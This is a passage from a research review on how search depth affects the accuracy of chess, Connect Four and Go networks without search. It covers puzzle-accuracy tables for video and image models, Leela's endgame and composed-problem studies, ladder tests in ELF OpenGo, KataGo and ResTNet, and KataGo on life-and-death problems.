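
The next table groups the puzzles by required search depth. Only the first move is scored, so a longer solution cannot directly lower the result.

| Required depth | Puzzles | Video model | Image model | Mate, capture or check rule | Majority of 16 nearest positions | Random legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 29.2% | 5.6% |
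| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5% | 48.0% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 4.9% |
| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1% | 41.5% | 23.6% | 20.3% | 4.8% |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0% | 37.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8% | 39.3% | 24.1% | 15.9% | 5.1% |

The video model loses about 22 points between depth 1 and depths 2–3, then changes little. The mate, capture or check rule loses 19 points over the same range. Since that rule uses no lookahead beyond its own move, much of the first drop probably comes from the answers becoming less obvious rather than from a limit on the video model's lookahead.

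The flat part of the curve is less certain. Accuracy could still decline moderately there, because sampling error is about ±5 points for the 317 puzzles at depths 6–9 and about ±8 points for the 145 deepest. Even so, the video model beats the simple rule by at least 20 points in every group.

It also does well on sacrifices, where such a rule should do worst. In 699 of the test puzzles tagged as sacrifices, the first move itself gives up material. The video model found 52.6% of these moves and the image model 48.2%, while the rule and copying each found at most 26.6%.

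The depths in the table are nominal, not counts of plies. According to the Stockfish FAQ, depth would have an exact meaning in a plain search that examined every move, so a mate in five would require depth 9. But Stockfish discards most branches and searches important ones, such as checks, more deeply. At a nominal depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply.

Even at depth 1, Stockfish's answer may depend on a long exchange of pieces, because the engine follows captures to their end in what *General terms*, a glossary of engine programming, calls a quiescence search. The 7,748 puzzles in the first group are therefore best understood as those Stockfish solves immediately, and many may still require another player to calculate several plies ahead.

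### Why puzzle rating is hard to separate from depth

Deep puzzles and puzzles with long solutions also tend to have high ratings, so comparing puzzles by depth or solution length partly compares them by rating. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that harder puzzles on Chess.com tend to require more moves. Martin's *Normalized Popularity Scores of Selected Chess Puzzle Themes on Lichess* found that three-move solutions become more common as ratings rise, until solutions of four or more moves begin to replace them. *Deep Analysis of Lichess Puzzles*, which covers 5.5 million puzzles, found that mates in one have low ratings and long puzzles have higher ones.

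Part of this connection follows from how the ratings work. People must find every move to beat a puzzle, so the $p^n$ effect enters the rating too. Lichess uses a system called Glicko-2, which, as *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains, differs from the older Elo system mainly in tracking how uncertain each rating is. The simpler Elo formula is enough to show the size of the effect. If players with rating $R$ solve a puzzle with probability $s$, its rating is

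$$R + 400\log_{10}\frac{1-s}{s}$$

If these players find each move 80% of the time, they solve 80% of one-move puzzles and 41% of four-move puzzles. The formula puts the one-move puzzles 241 points below the players and the four-move puzzles 64 points above them. The two ratings differ by about 300 points, although no single move is harder than any other.

The ratings also reflect what is difficult for networks and engines. In *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles*, Björkqvist describes the winning entry in a 2025 competition to predict Lichess ratings from the position and solution alone. Its inputs include the length of the solution, the probability that various chess networks play the right moves without search, and whether Stockfish finds the move within several search limits. Comparing puzzles of equal rating therefore probably holds part of their depth constant too.

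Razlighi and colleagues compared the 462 puzzles that need depth 6 or more with the others. Overall, the video model finds the first move in 42.2% of the deep puzzles and about 65% of the others, a gap of 23 points. The image model's gap is about 25 points. When puzzles in the same rating band are compared, the gap shrinks to 2.4 points for the video model and 8.3 for the image model. With so few deep puzzles, the 2.4-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

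Depth may be important even though the adjusted gaps are small. If depth makes a puzzle harder for people, it raises the puzzle's rating, so adjusting for rating removes some of the effect being measured. The adjusted comparison also matches deep puzzles with unusually difficult shallow ones, because a shallow puzzle can have the same rating as a deep one only if something else makes it hard, such as a move that looks wrong. The unadjusted gap has the opposite problem, because it includes the effects of other difficulties that deep puzzles tend to have. The effect of depth itself is probably between the two.

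Curves of accuracy against rating are even harder to interpret, because longer solutions are more common among highly rated puzzles and directly lower the score when every move must be correct. The image model gets every move right in 89.8% of puzzles rated below 1000 and 3.8% of those rated above 2500. Ruoss and colleagues also grouped their results by rating and required the full sequence of moves.

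### How far the results apply to chess networks

Razlighi and colleagues' models are image generators that play much worse than a dedicated chess network. They can misread a piece or fail to draw a legal move in any position. These errors lower accuracy at every depth, so they can make a decline with depth look smaller than it would be in a stronger player.

The models also had far less chess training than Leela, and they learned from single correct moves instead of search results. Increasing the number of puzzles from one million to three million raised the image model's accuracy from 39.9% to 56.0% with full sampling, and the gains showed no sign of slowing.

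The format of the answer also affects accuracy. Razlighi and colleagues trained a classifier that scores every pair of starting and destination squares on one million puzzles. It reached 78.5% after eight passes through the data, compared with 50.5% for a video model after one pass through the same puzzles. Their results show that first-move accuracy can stay nearly flat over a wide range of required depths, but not the depth at which a strong chess network's accuracy would start to fall.

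### Longer mates and longer wins in Connect Four

Mate length avoids the problems with Stockfish's nominal depth. This table again scores only the first move.

| Puzzle ends in | Video model | Image model | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 92.4% | 90.4% | 853 |
| Mate in two | 87.2% | 85.3% | 944 |
| Mate in three | 76.7% | 69.6% | 313 |
| Mate in four or more | 64.4% | 64.4% | 90 |
| No mate | 57.5% | 56.4% | 7,800 |

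Accuracy falls by 26 to 28 points from mates in one to mates in four or more. Having to get more moves right cannot explain this, because only the first move is scored. The loss between mates in one and mates in three is clear, but the size of the further drop to mates in four or more is uncertain, since 90 puzzles leave a margin of about 10 points either way. Both models still find the first move of a long mate more often than the first move of a puzzle without a mate, so the kind of tactic can matter as much as its length.

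Connect Four provides a check with exact distances. In this game, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. A solver computes how many moves the winning side needs. Razlighi and colleagues trained an image model on 200,000 positions and tested it on 1,000 in which neither side had an immediate win or threat. In positions that were already won, it chose a column that kept the win at these rates:

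| Winner's moves to victory | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win kept | 81.5% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 72.5% |

The model's accuracy drops somewhat at the longest distances, but it still keeps the win in almost three quarters of those positions. Several columns may keep the win, so a guess is far more likely to succeed than in a chess puzzle. Razlighi and colleagues compared the model with a simple rule that picks a winning move if there is one, blocks an immediate loss, and otherwise picks a move near the centre. The model beat this rule by 14 to 21 points in every group.

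### Tests that vary depth in a single decision

Razlighi and colleagues also built two artificial tasks that let them change the distance to the decisive fact and little else. In the first, a path forks into two corridors of equal length, and a wall blocks one of them some number of cells ahead. The model has to choose the open corridor with its first step. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A video model trained only on the correct first step chose it 99.4% of the time when the wall was one cell away, 92.8% at two cells and 57.8% at three. Its accuracy was at chance from five cells onward. Another model trained on the same maps for the same number of training steps, but also learned to draw the next eight moves of the route. Its first step was correct at least 99% of the time when the wall was up to eight cells away, and 91.6% of the time at twelve.

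The first model had a short reach at first, but with eight times as much training it solved every fork in the test. A sharp drop in accuracy with depth can therefore mean that a network has not yet learned to use distant information, even though its architecture allows it to.

The second task is to place queens on a board so that none attacks another. In each test position, the model chooses between two squares for the next queen. One allows a complete solution, and the other leads to a dead end immediately, after one more queen, or after two more. A model trained only to predict the next placement chose correctly 71.7%, 62.3% and 48.5% of the time at these three distances. Training to draw all the missing queens raised accuracy to 90.4%, 80.2% and 58.7%, but accuracy still fell as the dead end moved further away. Each position requires only one choice, so this loss can't come from having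 to get more moves right.

Training on continuations also helped in chess, but it helped less on longer puzzles. It raised the first-move accuracy of a video model trained on one million puzzles from 33.7% to 41.7% with full sampling. The gain was 14.7 percentage points on one-move puzzles, 8.3 on two-move puzzles, 6.5 on three-move puzzles and 6.3 on longer ones.

### Signs of future moves inside the models

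Razlighi and colleagues used probes to test whether the image model represents moves that it has not drawn. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. Their probes ranked the board's squares by how likely each was to belong to the opponent's reply, or to the solver's move after that. The researchers excluded the squares of earlier moves so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the mark of the move being drawn.

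The scores below are average precision, which would be 100% if the squares of the future move always ranked first. The network tested was trained on one million puzzles.

| Information given to the probe | Opponent's reply | Solver's next move |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board and correct first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
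| Image model after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

A probe can get most of its score from the board and the first move, because many replies are easy to guess. Chess training raises the score over the best alternative by 7.0 points for the reply and 5.7 points for the following move. This is evidence that the network contains information about moves up to three plies ahead, but a probe cannot show whether the network uses it to choose its first move.

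The video model draws the continuation it expects, which is often too optimistic. The opponent's reply it draws is Stockfish's best reply in 51.4% of puzzles when the first move is correct, but in only 28.6% when the first move is wrong. After a wrong first move, the drawn reply leaves the solver's chance of winning 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would.

Razlighi and colleagues then tested whether the opponent's reply shown in the video affects the model's choice of first move. While the model was generating the video, they fixed the frames of the reply to show either a refutation of the first move or a weak response. In both conditions, the first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles.

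## Are there tests in which deeper chess problems are not harder?

In the tests of forced mates described so far, networks without search did worse as the mates got longer. But in endgames that computers have solved exactly, Leela's raw network made mistakes at shallow depths as well as deep ones. In problems invented by chess composers, it found the first moves of long mates more often than those of short ones.

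### Endgames with known answers

A program builds an endgame tablebase by working backwards from the end of the game, a method that *Learning to Play* (2026) calls retrograde analysis. It starts with every possible checkmate and finds the positions from which the winner can reach one in a single ply. Then it finds the positions in which every move by the loser leads to one of those. It repeats these two steps until no new wins appear, counting the plies to mate.

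Decision depth is the distance to mate that a correct decision depends on, and it comes from these counts. Haque and colleagues give an example of a drawn position in which Black is in check and has five legal moves. Two are king moves, which hold the draw. The other three block with the queen and lose in 15, 15 and 17 plies, so the decision depth is the longest of these, 17.

The test of Leela covered nine endgames with three or four pieces, counting the kings. It used every legal position in which a wrong move could change the result, about 20.7 million in total when mirror images are treated as one position. Leela played one move in each, and any move that preserved the result counted as correct.

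Haque and colleagues used two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received 60 updates since starting from random play, and its policy head made a mistake in 10% of the four-piece positions. The strong one was the best network of its generation up to May 2021, and its policy head made a mistake in 0.23% of them. The table shows the strong network's mistakes with and without search.

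| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes, policy method | Mistakes, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, rook or pawn against king alone | 54,031 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

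### Mistakes at rare depths

When Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by decision depth, the raw network's error rate was highest at depths with few positions, even at shallow depths, where the positions should be easy. They found the same relationship in all six four-piece endgames.

The pattern changed when Leela searched with 400 visits per move. In queen against rook, it then made no mistakes at shallow depths, however inaccurate the policy head was there. The remaining mistakes were all at greater depths, but the error rate did not rise steadily with depth and was unrelated to the number of positions. In queen against queen and pawn against queen, Leela still made a few shallow mistakes with search.

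Search works well at shallow depths because some visits reach a checkmate or an obviously won position, which corrects the estimates for the positions leading to it. At greater depths, the search relies on the value head for longer. In one position from the study, with a decision depth of 33, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the White pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws.

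After the winning push, both pawns race to become queens. On the 15th ply, White gives a check on a1 that wins Black's new queen. The value head rates the winning line close to a draw at first, and above 0.99 only after that check. As a result, the search chose the drawing move until it had made about 2,700 visits.

The policy head was right from the start, but only narrowly, giving the winning push 0.356 and the drawing move 0.348. This is poor evidence that the network had calculated 15 plies ahead. Such cases are also rare. Among the 20.6 million four-piece positions, Haque and colleagues found 19 in which the policy head was right and searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 visits were all wrong.

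### Is training coverage the explanation?

Training coverage explains the results better than calculation does. If the raw network calculated its endgame moves, its mistakes should also have been concentrated at greater depths. The network learned from positions that came up in games, so it should be less accurate on kinds of position that rarely came up, whether the mate is 5 plies away or 50.

A network that contained the right move for every position would not need to calculate. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose creators built chess knowledge in directly. One version stored the distance to mate for every position with a rook or queen against a lone king. It forced mate from all 175,168 rook positions and all 144,508 queen positions, and the longest wins took 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen.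 Another version, which used general rules without stored distances, could force mate against every defence from only 8.7% of the rook positions and 29.2% of the queen positions.

A correct move 31 plies from mate therefore does not necessarily require look-ahead. Leela had no built-in tablebase, but it had trained on a very large number of games, and four-piece endgames contain a limited range of patterns.

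The evidence for coverage in Leela is indirect, because Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase and left counting those in the training games to future work. The two counts could differ a great deal. A won game played to checkmate usually passes through the shallow depths, so shallow positions could be common in training even if the tablebase contains few of them. The tablebase also includes many positions that sensible players would never reach. Miłosz and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that Leela's training games were played with search, while a weaker player without search reaches different positions.

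The high error rates at rare depths could have other explanations. For example, positions at those depths might have fewer correct moves, which would make a mistake more likely even with equal training. Haque and colleagues did not compare positions with the same number of correct moves.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested the effect of coverage more directly. They trained small AlphaZero-style networks on Connect Four and counted how often each position occurred in the training games. When they ranked the positions from most to least common, the frequency of the position with rank $n$ was roughly

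$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. At $\alpha = 1$, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one.

They then compared the value head's estimate $v$ with a solver's exact result $z$, using the squared error $(z-v)^2$. As positions became rarer, the average error tended to rise, but the solver's time fell exponentially because rare positions tend to come late in the game, when little is left to calculate. The networks were therefore most accurate on the positions that require the most search.

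This is good evidence that familiarity can matter more than depth, at least in a small game, but it does not settle the question for chess. Connect Four games keep returning to the same early positions, so a network can nearly memorize their values, while a middlegame chess puzzle is usually new to the network. Neumann and Gros also measured the value head, whereas Haque and colleagues measured the policy head.

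Coverage does affect puzzle accuracy in chess. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, whose networks solved more puzzles when every distinct position was equally likely to appear in training than when positions appeared as often as they do in human games.

### Five pieces and a comparison with Stockfish

Haque and colleagues also tested the strong network on the five-piece endgame of king, queen and rook against king and queen. They sampled 1% of the positions and kept 830,716 in which a mistake was possible. The policy head made a mistake in 1.86% of these. The error rate fell to 0.086% with a search of 400 visits and to 0.028% with 1,600.

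The raw network's mistakes were again most frequent at depths with few positions. With search, the error rate tended to rise with depth, though still irregularly. In one position with a decision depth of 43, the policy head chose a winning rook move, but the search switched to a drawing move after 36 visits and settled on a winning move only after more than 80,000 visits.

The policy head's average error rate rose from 0.009% with three pieces to 0.23% with four and 1.86% with five. This fits the coverage explanation, since each extra piece multiplies the number of possible positions and leaves less training for each. But extra pieces also make positions more complicated, and Haque and colleagues chose this five-piece endgame partly because it contains difficult positions. We therefore cannot tell how much of the increase is due to coverage.

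The longest win in this endgame takes 131 plies. White is in check and has four legal moves, of which two win, one draws and one loses. The policy head and value head both gave their highest score to one of the winning moves. This is a correct decision at great depth, but a random choice would have been right half the time.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to 17 endgames and to Stockfish's own neural network. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%. Searching up to 400 positions greatly improved both programs on the four sets of positions that Sadmine and colleagues retested.

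They did not group the results by decision depth, but for endgames in which Black's only piece besides the king was a pawn, they checked whether White was attacking the pawn in winning positions. In queen and rook against pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions that Stockfish misplayed, compared with 58% of those it played correctly. Human players rarely miss the chance to capture a last pawn, so some of these mistakes were probably in easy positions. Leela showed the opposite tendency in all eight endgames of this kind, making mistakes more often when White was not attacking the pawn. In rook against pawn, for example, White was attacking the pawn in 3% of the positions Leela misplayed and 29% of those it played correctly.

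The error rates in the two studies are not comparable. In queen against lone king, Leela made 173 mistakes in the 2023 test, while the strong network in the 2021 test made none. Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to a rating of 2850 to make the comparison fair, and this may have weakened Leela.

All of these networks are old. The strong network of 2021 was convolutional, while BT4, which Lin and colleagues tested on mates in one to five, is a transformer and much newer. Current networks may make far fewer endgame mistakes, and their mistakes may be distributed differently across depths.

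### Leela on composed problems

Composed chess problems are a harder test for a network that relies on familiar patterns. Composers design positions to have surprising solutions, and many of these positions would never arise in a game. After Jenner and colleagues reported look-ahead inside Leela, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, used such problems to argue for a different interpretation.

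The writer, p.b., collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German chess composition association. Many used invented rules. After removing these and checking the solutions with Stockfish, the writer had 54,424 problems in which White moves first and wins.

Most of these problems were still unsuitable because White often has so much material that nearly any move wins. The difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

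Leela's policy head found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, and it did so more often when the mate was longer. If it had found these moves by calculating to the mate, longer mates should have been harder, as they are for people.

The value head's estimates did not depend on mate length either. White's estimated winning chance averaged about 40% when Leela found the first move of a mate, whether the mate was short or long, and about 30% when Leela missed it. The estimate also fell to nearly zero when White was far behind in material, even in problems where Leela had found the winning move, whereas a person who had seen the mate would ignore the missing material.

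In p.b.'s view, Leela mostly recognizes patterns that span several moves. For example, it might have learned that a certain sacrifice tends to work when a rook can later reach an open file. Such a pattern includes information about future moves, but the network needs many examples to learn when it holds, whereas a general procedure for calculating moves would carry over to unfamiliar positions with much less training. The writer accepted that some look-ahead might contribute occasionally, but ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength.

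Erik Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela. It could still find many of the first moves because they looked natural, without working out why they won. Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid this in their own study by discarding puzzles that a much smaller network found easy. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, so the two disagreed mainly about what this test could show.

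### Could the first moves have been guessable?

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so Leela cannot have been guessing at random. But it might have found the right moves from general features of the position, such as an exposed king.

Guessable first moves would raise accuracy at every mate length, so they would make long mates look easier than short ones only if the first moves of long mates were more guessable. This is close to p.b.'s explanation that a composer with only a few moves has to put more of the surprise into the first one. If that is correct, the rise in accuracy with mate length is no longer good evidence against look-ahead.

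A simple model shows the problem. Suppose the first move looks natural in a share $g$ of the problems, and the network solves a share $r$ of the others by looking ahead. Its accuracy is

$$a = g + (1-g)\,r$$

As an invented example, suppose $g$ is 30% for short mates and 55% for long ones, while $r$ falls from 30% to zero. Accuracy then rises from 51% to 55%, so it can rise with mate length even when the network has lost all of its look-ahead on the long mates.

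The image generators that Razlighi and colleagues tested on Lichess puzzles found the first move less often as mates got longer, even when only that move was scored. Those puzzles come from real games, so the contrast with the flat or rising accuracy on composed problems suggests that how composers design problems matters. It could also reflect the difference between an image generator and Leela.

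The selection of problems may also have contributed. Only 3.5% of the 54,424 problems had a single winning move, and the short mates among them could differ from the long ones in other ways, such as the balance of material or the number of threats against White's king. There are also only about 140 of these problems for each mate length on average, and a group of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The evidence that long mates were easier is therefore weaker than the evidence that they were not much harder.

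### Were the problems too hard?

Leela's estimates of White's winning chances support Jenner's view that the network usually did not understand these positions. Every problem is a win for White, yet even when the policy head chose the right move, the value head put White's winning chances at only 40% on average.

The small gap between the value head's averages for solved and missed mates also limits how often Leela could have seen the win. Suppose the value head gives 100% whenever the network has seen the mate and otherwise averages 30%, as it did for the missed mates. An average of 40% for the solved mates would then mean that the network had seen about one seventh of them. The true share could be lower because, as p.b. notes, solved and missed problems may differ in other ways.

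The value head does not always reflect a win that the network can recognize one ply later. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* includes a Lichess puzzle in which a queen sacrifice forces mate. In the starting position, Leela's value head gave the solver a 12.3% chance of winning and an 82.3% chance of losing. After the sacrifice, it gave a 100% chance of winning. A low winning chance at the start is therefore weak evidence about what the policy head used to choose its move.

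Unusual compositions may also be hard for Leela even with search. *Chess AI* reports that Stockfish did better than Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, though this is a single problem chosen for its difficulty.

If the problems were too hard, we learn little from the test about easier positions. A person who understood none of the long mates could still find some of their first moves and calculate a mate in three correctly in an ordinary game. The test is evidence against the strong claim that Leela has a general method of calculation that works equally well in unfamiliar positions. Jenner did not make that claim, and expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

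Jenner made three predictions that would help test his explanation. A much weaker network should give the correct first moves a substantial probability. Leela should be less confident on these problems than on the ones in his study. It should also get some of the later moves wrong after finding the first one, which would suggest that it had not computed the whole solution. He offered to run these tests if p.b. shared the problems.

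The writer had considered removing problems that a weaker network could solve, but worried that this would select problems that are hard for all such networks. Researchers could avoid this by grouping problems according to the probability a weak network gives the correct first move, then comparing short and long mates within each group. If they also required Leela to play every move correctly, a flat curve of accuracy against depth would be much harder to explain by guessing.

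## How well do Go networks without search read ladders and life-and-death problems?

Long forced mates in chess usually allow more defences than short ones, so a test that varies mate length also varies how many lines the solver must consider. Ladders in Go hardly branch, so testing accuracy on ladders of increasing length would almost isolate the effect of length.

No published study appears to measure how the accuracy of a Go network without search changes with the length of a ladder or life-and-death problem. The available studies either used search or report one average accuracy for problems of all lengths.

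### A ladder from the first move to the last

Go players name points by a column letter and a row number, counted from the lower left corner and skipping the letter I. Suppose White has a stone on D4, Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3, and the rest of the board is empty. It is Black's turn.

1. Black plays D5, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, at E4.
2. White extends to E4 and now has liberties at E5 and F4.
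3. Black plays F4, leaving only E5.
4. White extends to E5 and has liberties at E6 and F5.
5. Black plays E6, leaving only F5.
6. White extends to F5 and has liberties at F6 and G5.

White's situation after the sixth ply is the same as after the second, but one column further right and one row higher. This pattern repeats every four plies until ply 58, when White extends to T18 at the right edge and the only remaining liberty is the corner point. Black fills it on ply 59 and captures 30 stones.

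White must extend at every turn in this sequence to avoid immediate capture. Black has two ways to threaten capture at each turn, but one of them fails at once. If Black plays E5 on the third ply instead of F4, White extends to F4 and has three liberties, enough to escape. A program can therefore work out the ladder's outcome by examining about a hundred positions, and each additional step adds only a few more.

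If White also has a stone on Q16, near the opposite corner, the first 45 plies can be the same, but on ply 46 White extends to Q15 and connects to that stone. The group then has three liberties, so Black can no longer threaten to capture it. The black stones along the path have so many weaknesses that White can often attack two of them at once. A single stone 12 columns and 12 rows away from D4 therefore turns Black's first move at D5 from a good move into a serious mistake.

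Researchers could use this to build a test in which the stones around D4 stay the same and only the distance to the deciding stone changes. Razlighi and colleagues' corridor mazes had the same design, with a wall some number of cells ahead. A longer ladder also covers more of the board, so if a network failed on it, the test would not show whether it failed because it could not carry out enough steps or because it could not combine information from distant points.

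### ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders

The best-known ladder tests come from ELF OpenGo, a Go program that Facebook built in 2018 as an open copy of AlphaZero. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) attribute some sudden drops in the program's estimated winning chances during those games to weaknesses such as ladders, even though it was using about 80,000 search visits per move. The professionals could not keep the advantage they gained.

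Tian and colleagues let the early version play on a public server for Go programs and collected 100 games that contained ladders. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections, making eight versions of each position. They then trained a new network from scratch on 20 million self-play games and measured how often it made ladder mistakes at different points in training.

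The network's mistake rate on ladders fluctuated a great deal. It generally fell while the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, stayed the same. After each cut in the learning rate, it rose and then fell again. The final network still made mistakes, and Tian and colleagues conclude that it never fully mastered ladders.

All of these tests used search, with 1,600 or 6,400 visits per move. The larger search generally reduced the number of mistakes but did not eliminate them. The raw network would probably do worse, but the study did not test it or group the ladders by length. The positions also came from one program's games, so they may include an unusually large share of ladders that are hard for such programs.

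Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and have to memorize particular situations. In an article about the same experiments, Facebook AI Research (2019) wrote that the network probably needs extra training for each additional length of ladder, because it does not learn a rule that works for all of them. If so, accuracy should fall at the lengths that the network has seen least often, and the length at which it falls should increase as training continues. That would resemble the maze results, where more training let a network detect walls further ahead, but Facebook AI Research did not test it.

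The article also explains why search has trouble with ladders. The probabilities of the correct moves multiply, as they do in long chess puzzles, so even at 95% per move, the 59 moves in the example above have a combined probability of only about 5%. The search may therefore spend many visits on side branches before it reaches the end of a long ladder. Its chance of reading the ladder correctly is not simply 5%, however, because Monte Carlo tree search does not just pick moves at random.

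### KataGo receives the answer as an input

KataGo avoids most of this difficulty because ordinary code works out the ladders before the network runs. In the version Wu described in 2020, the network receives 18 yes-or-no inputs for every point on the board, and four of them describe ladders. One marks stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, two give the same information for the previous two positions, and the fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder.

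Another three inputs mark stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count liberties itself. Counting is hard for a large group because it requires combining information from all of the group's stones.

Wu included the ladder inputs, which earlier Go programs also used, to speed up training. When Wu removed all inputs that depend on special knowledge of Go, along with two minor rules about passing, the network needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu did not remove the ladder inputs separately, so their share of the benefit is unknown.

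KataGo's inputs mark the results of existing ladders, so its success on them is no evidence that its network has learned to read ladders. The network still has to evaluate whether a ladder is worth playing, since capturing two stones may matter less than a move elsewhere. The inputs cannot mark the result of a ladder that will form only after several more moves, so choosing the right move before it forms would be better evidence of look-ahead. Wu did not test such positions.

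### Ladder information inside two networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether a network contains information about how ladders end. The paper compares an ordinary convolutional network with its own design, ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer blocks.

A convolutional layer combines each point with its close neighbours, so information crosses the board in small steps. A transformer block uses attention to combine information from any two points at once. ResTNet uses both, turning the board's 361 points into a list before each transformer block and putting them back in their places afterwards.

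The order of the blocks had a large effect on playing strength. Ju and colleagues trained six-block networks on a 9 by 9 board and had them play against several versions of KataGo. The all-convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and the all-transformer network won 39.9%. The best arrangement, two convolutional blocks then one transformer block, repeated once, won 60.8%.

For the full-size board, they trained two ten-block networks on one million games by strong amateurs. One network was entirely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. They then froze both networks and trained a small extra output, called a probe, to predict whether the defender in a ladder would escape. Razlighi and colleagues used similar probes to look for future chess moves.

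The ladders came from the same collection of amateur games, with equal numbers of escapes and captures. On 166,500 test patterns, the extra output was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with ResTNet, with a statistical uncertainty of about a quarter of a percentage point. Both results are too low for the networks to have received the ladder's outcome as an input, as KataGo does.

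The scoring was stricter than a choice between two answers, so the convolutional network's 59% should not be compared directly with the 50% that guessing would give. The output ranged from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and Ju and colleagues counted any value between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong. If a fifth of the network's answers fell in that range, it would have been right in about 74% of the remaining cases. Ju and colleagues do not report how many answers were uncertain, so part of the 21-point gap could reflect confidence rather than knowledge of the outcome.

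They do not split the results by ladder length either, so ResTNet might be better at every length or only on long ladders that end far from where they start. An advantage only on long ladders would point to a problem with distance across the board, which attention is meant to solve. ResTNet also did better on loop-shaped groups, which can also cover much of the board, but a general improvement could explain that result too.

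Ju and colleagues show one position that fits the idea that attention helps with distance. Three black stones can escape by a sequence that connects them to a fourth stone further away. At the point where the sequence starts, one part of a transformer block gives high weight to all four stones. This is a single chosen example, and it does not show that the network used the distant stone to choose a move.

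The 80% also doesn't measure how often ResTNet would play ladders correctly. As with other probes, the policy head may not use the information that the extra output extracts, and it may use information in a form that the extra output cannot extract.

### What life-and-death problems demand

Life-and-death problems are usually much shorter than the longest ladders, but they require far more calculation. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much calculation they require. An exact solver proves whether a group will live, rather than estimating it, by finding a successful reply to every move the opponent could make.

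The solver limits its search by working out which part of the board could affect the result and ignoring the opponent's moves elsewhere. It also stores solved local patterns for reuse. Shih and colleagues gave it 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional player Cho Chikun. It solved 83 within five minutes each, enough time to search about 200,000 positions. A version that could reuse results only for identical whole-board positions solved 68.

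For six of the solved problems, the better solver had to search between 12,566 and 94,313 positions. One that took 90,649 is not considered difficult for experienced players. By comparison, about a hundred positions are enough for the 59-ply ladder.

A network does not need a complete proof to choose the first move, but Shih and colleagues describe cases in which the small network that guided their solver made errors early in the solution. In one problem, its estimates of the result were inaccurate for the first two moves and agreed with White's win only after the third. In another, the fifth move was a choice between a quick way to live and a longer one. The network gave the quick way a probability of 0.13 and the longer one 0.24, and the version of the solver that could not reuse local patterns spent about 300,000 simulations on the longer way. The researchers selected these two problems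 for discussion, so the examples cannot show how often such errors occur or whether they become more common in longer problems.

The solver also found correct answers that were missing from the book. In one problem, a move that the book marks as a failure does save the group, though with less territory. In another, the solver found a second way to live. A test that accepts only the book's answer would count both moves as mistakes. The risk of marking correct moves wrong is bigger here than in Lichess puzzles.

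### KataGo on problems of increasing difficulty

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of life-and-death problems built mainly to test language models, with KataGo included for comparison. The test used 200 problems at each of three difficulty levels and scored only the first move. The player chose from four moves in one version and could choose any move on the board in the other.

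KataGo used search in these results, with 200 visits per problem. The table also includes a plain Monte Carlo tree search with the same budget but no neural network. The average solution length counts moves by both players.

| Level | Average solution length | KataGo, four choices | KataGo, any move | No network, four choices | No network, any move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.8 | 97% | 49% | 33% | 5% |
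| Medium | 6.6 | 75% | 46% | 32% | 1% |
| Hard | 11.9 | 58% | about 42% | 22% | 1% |

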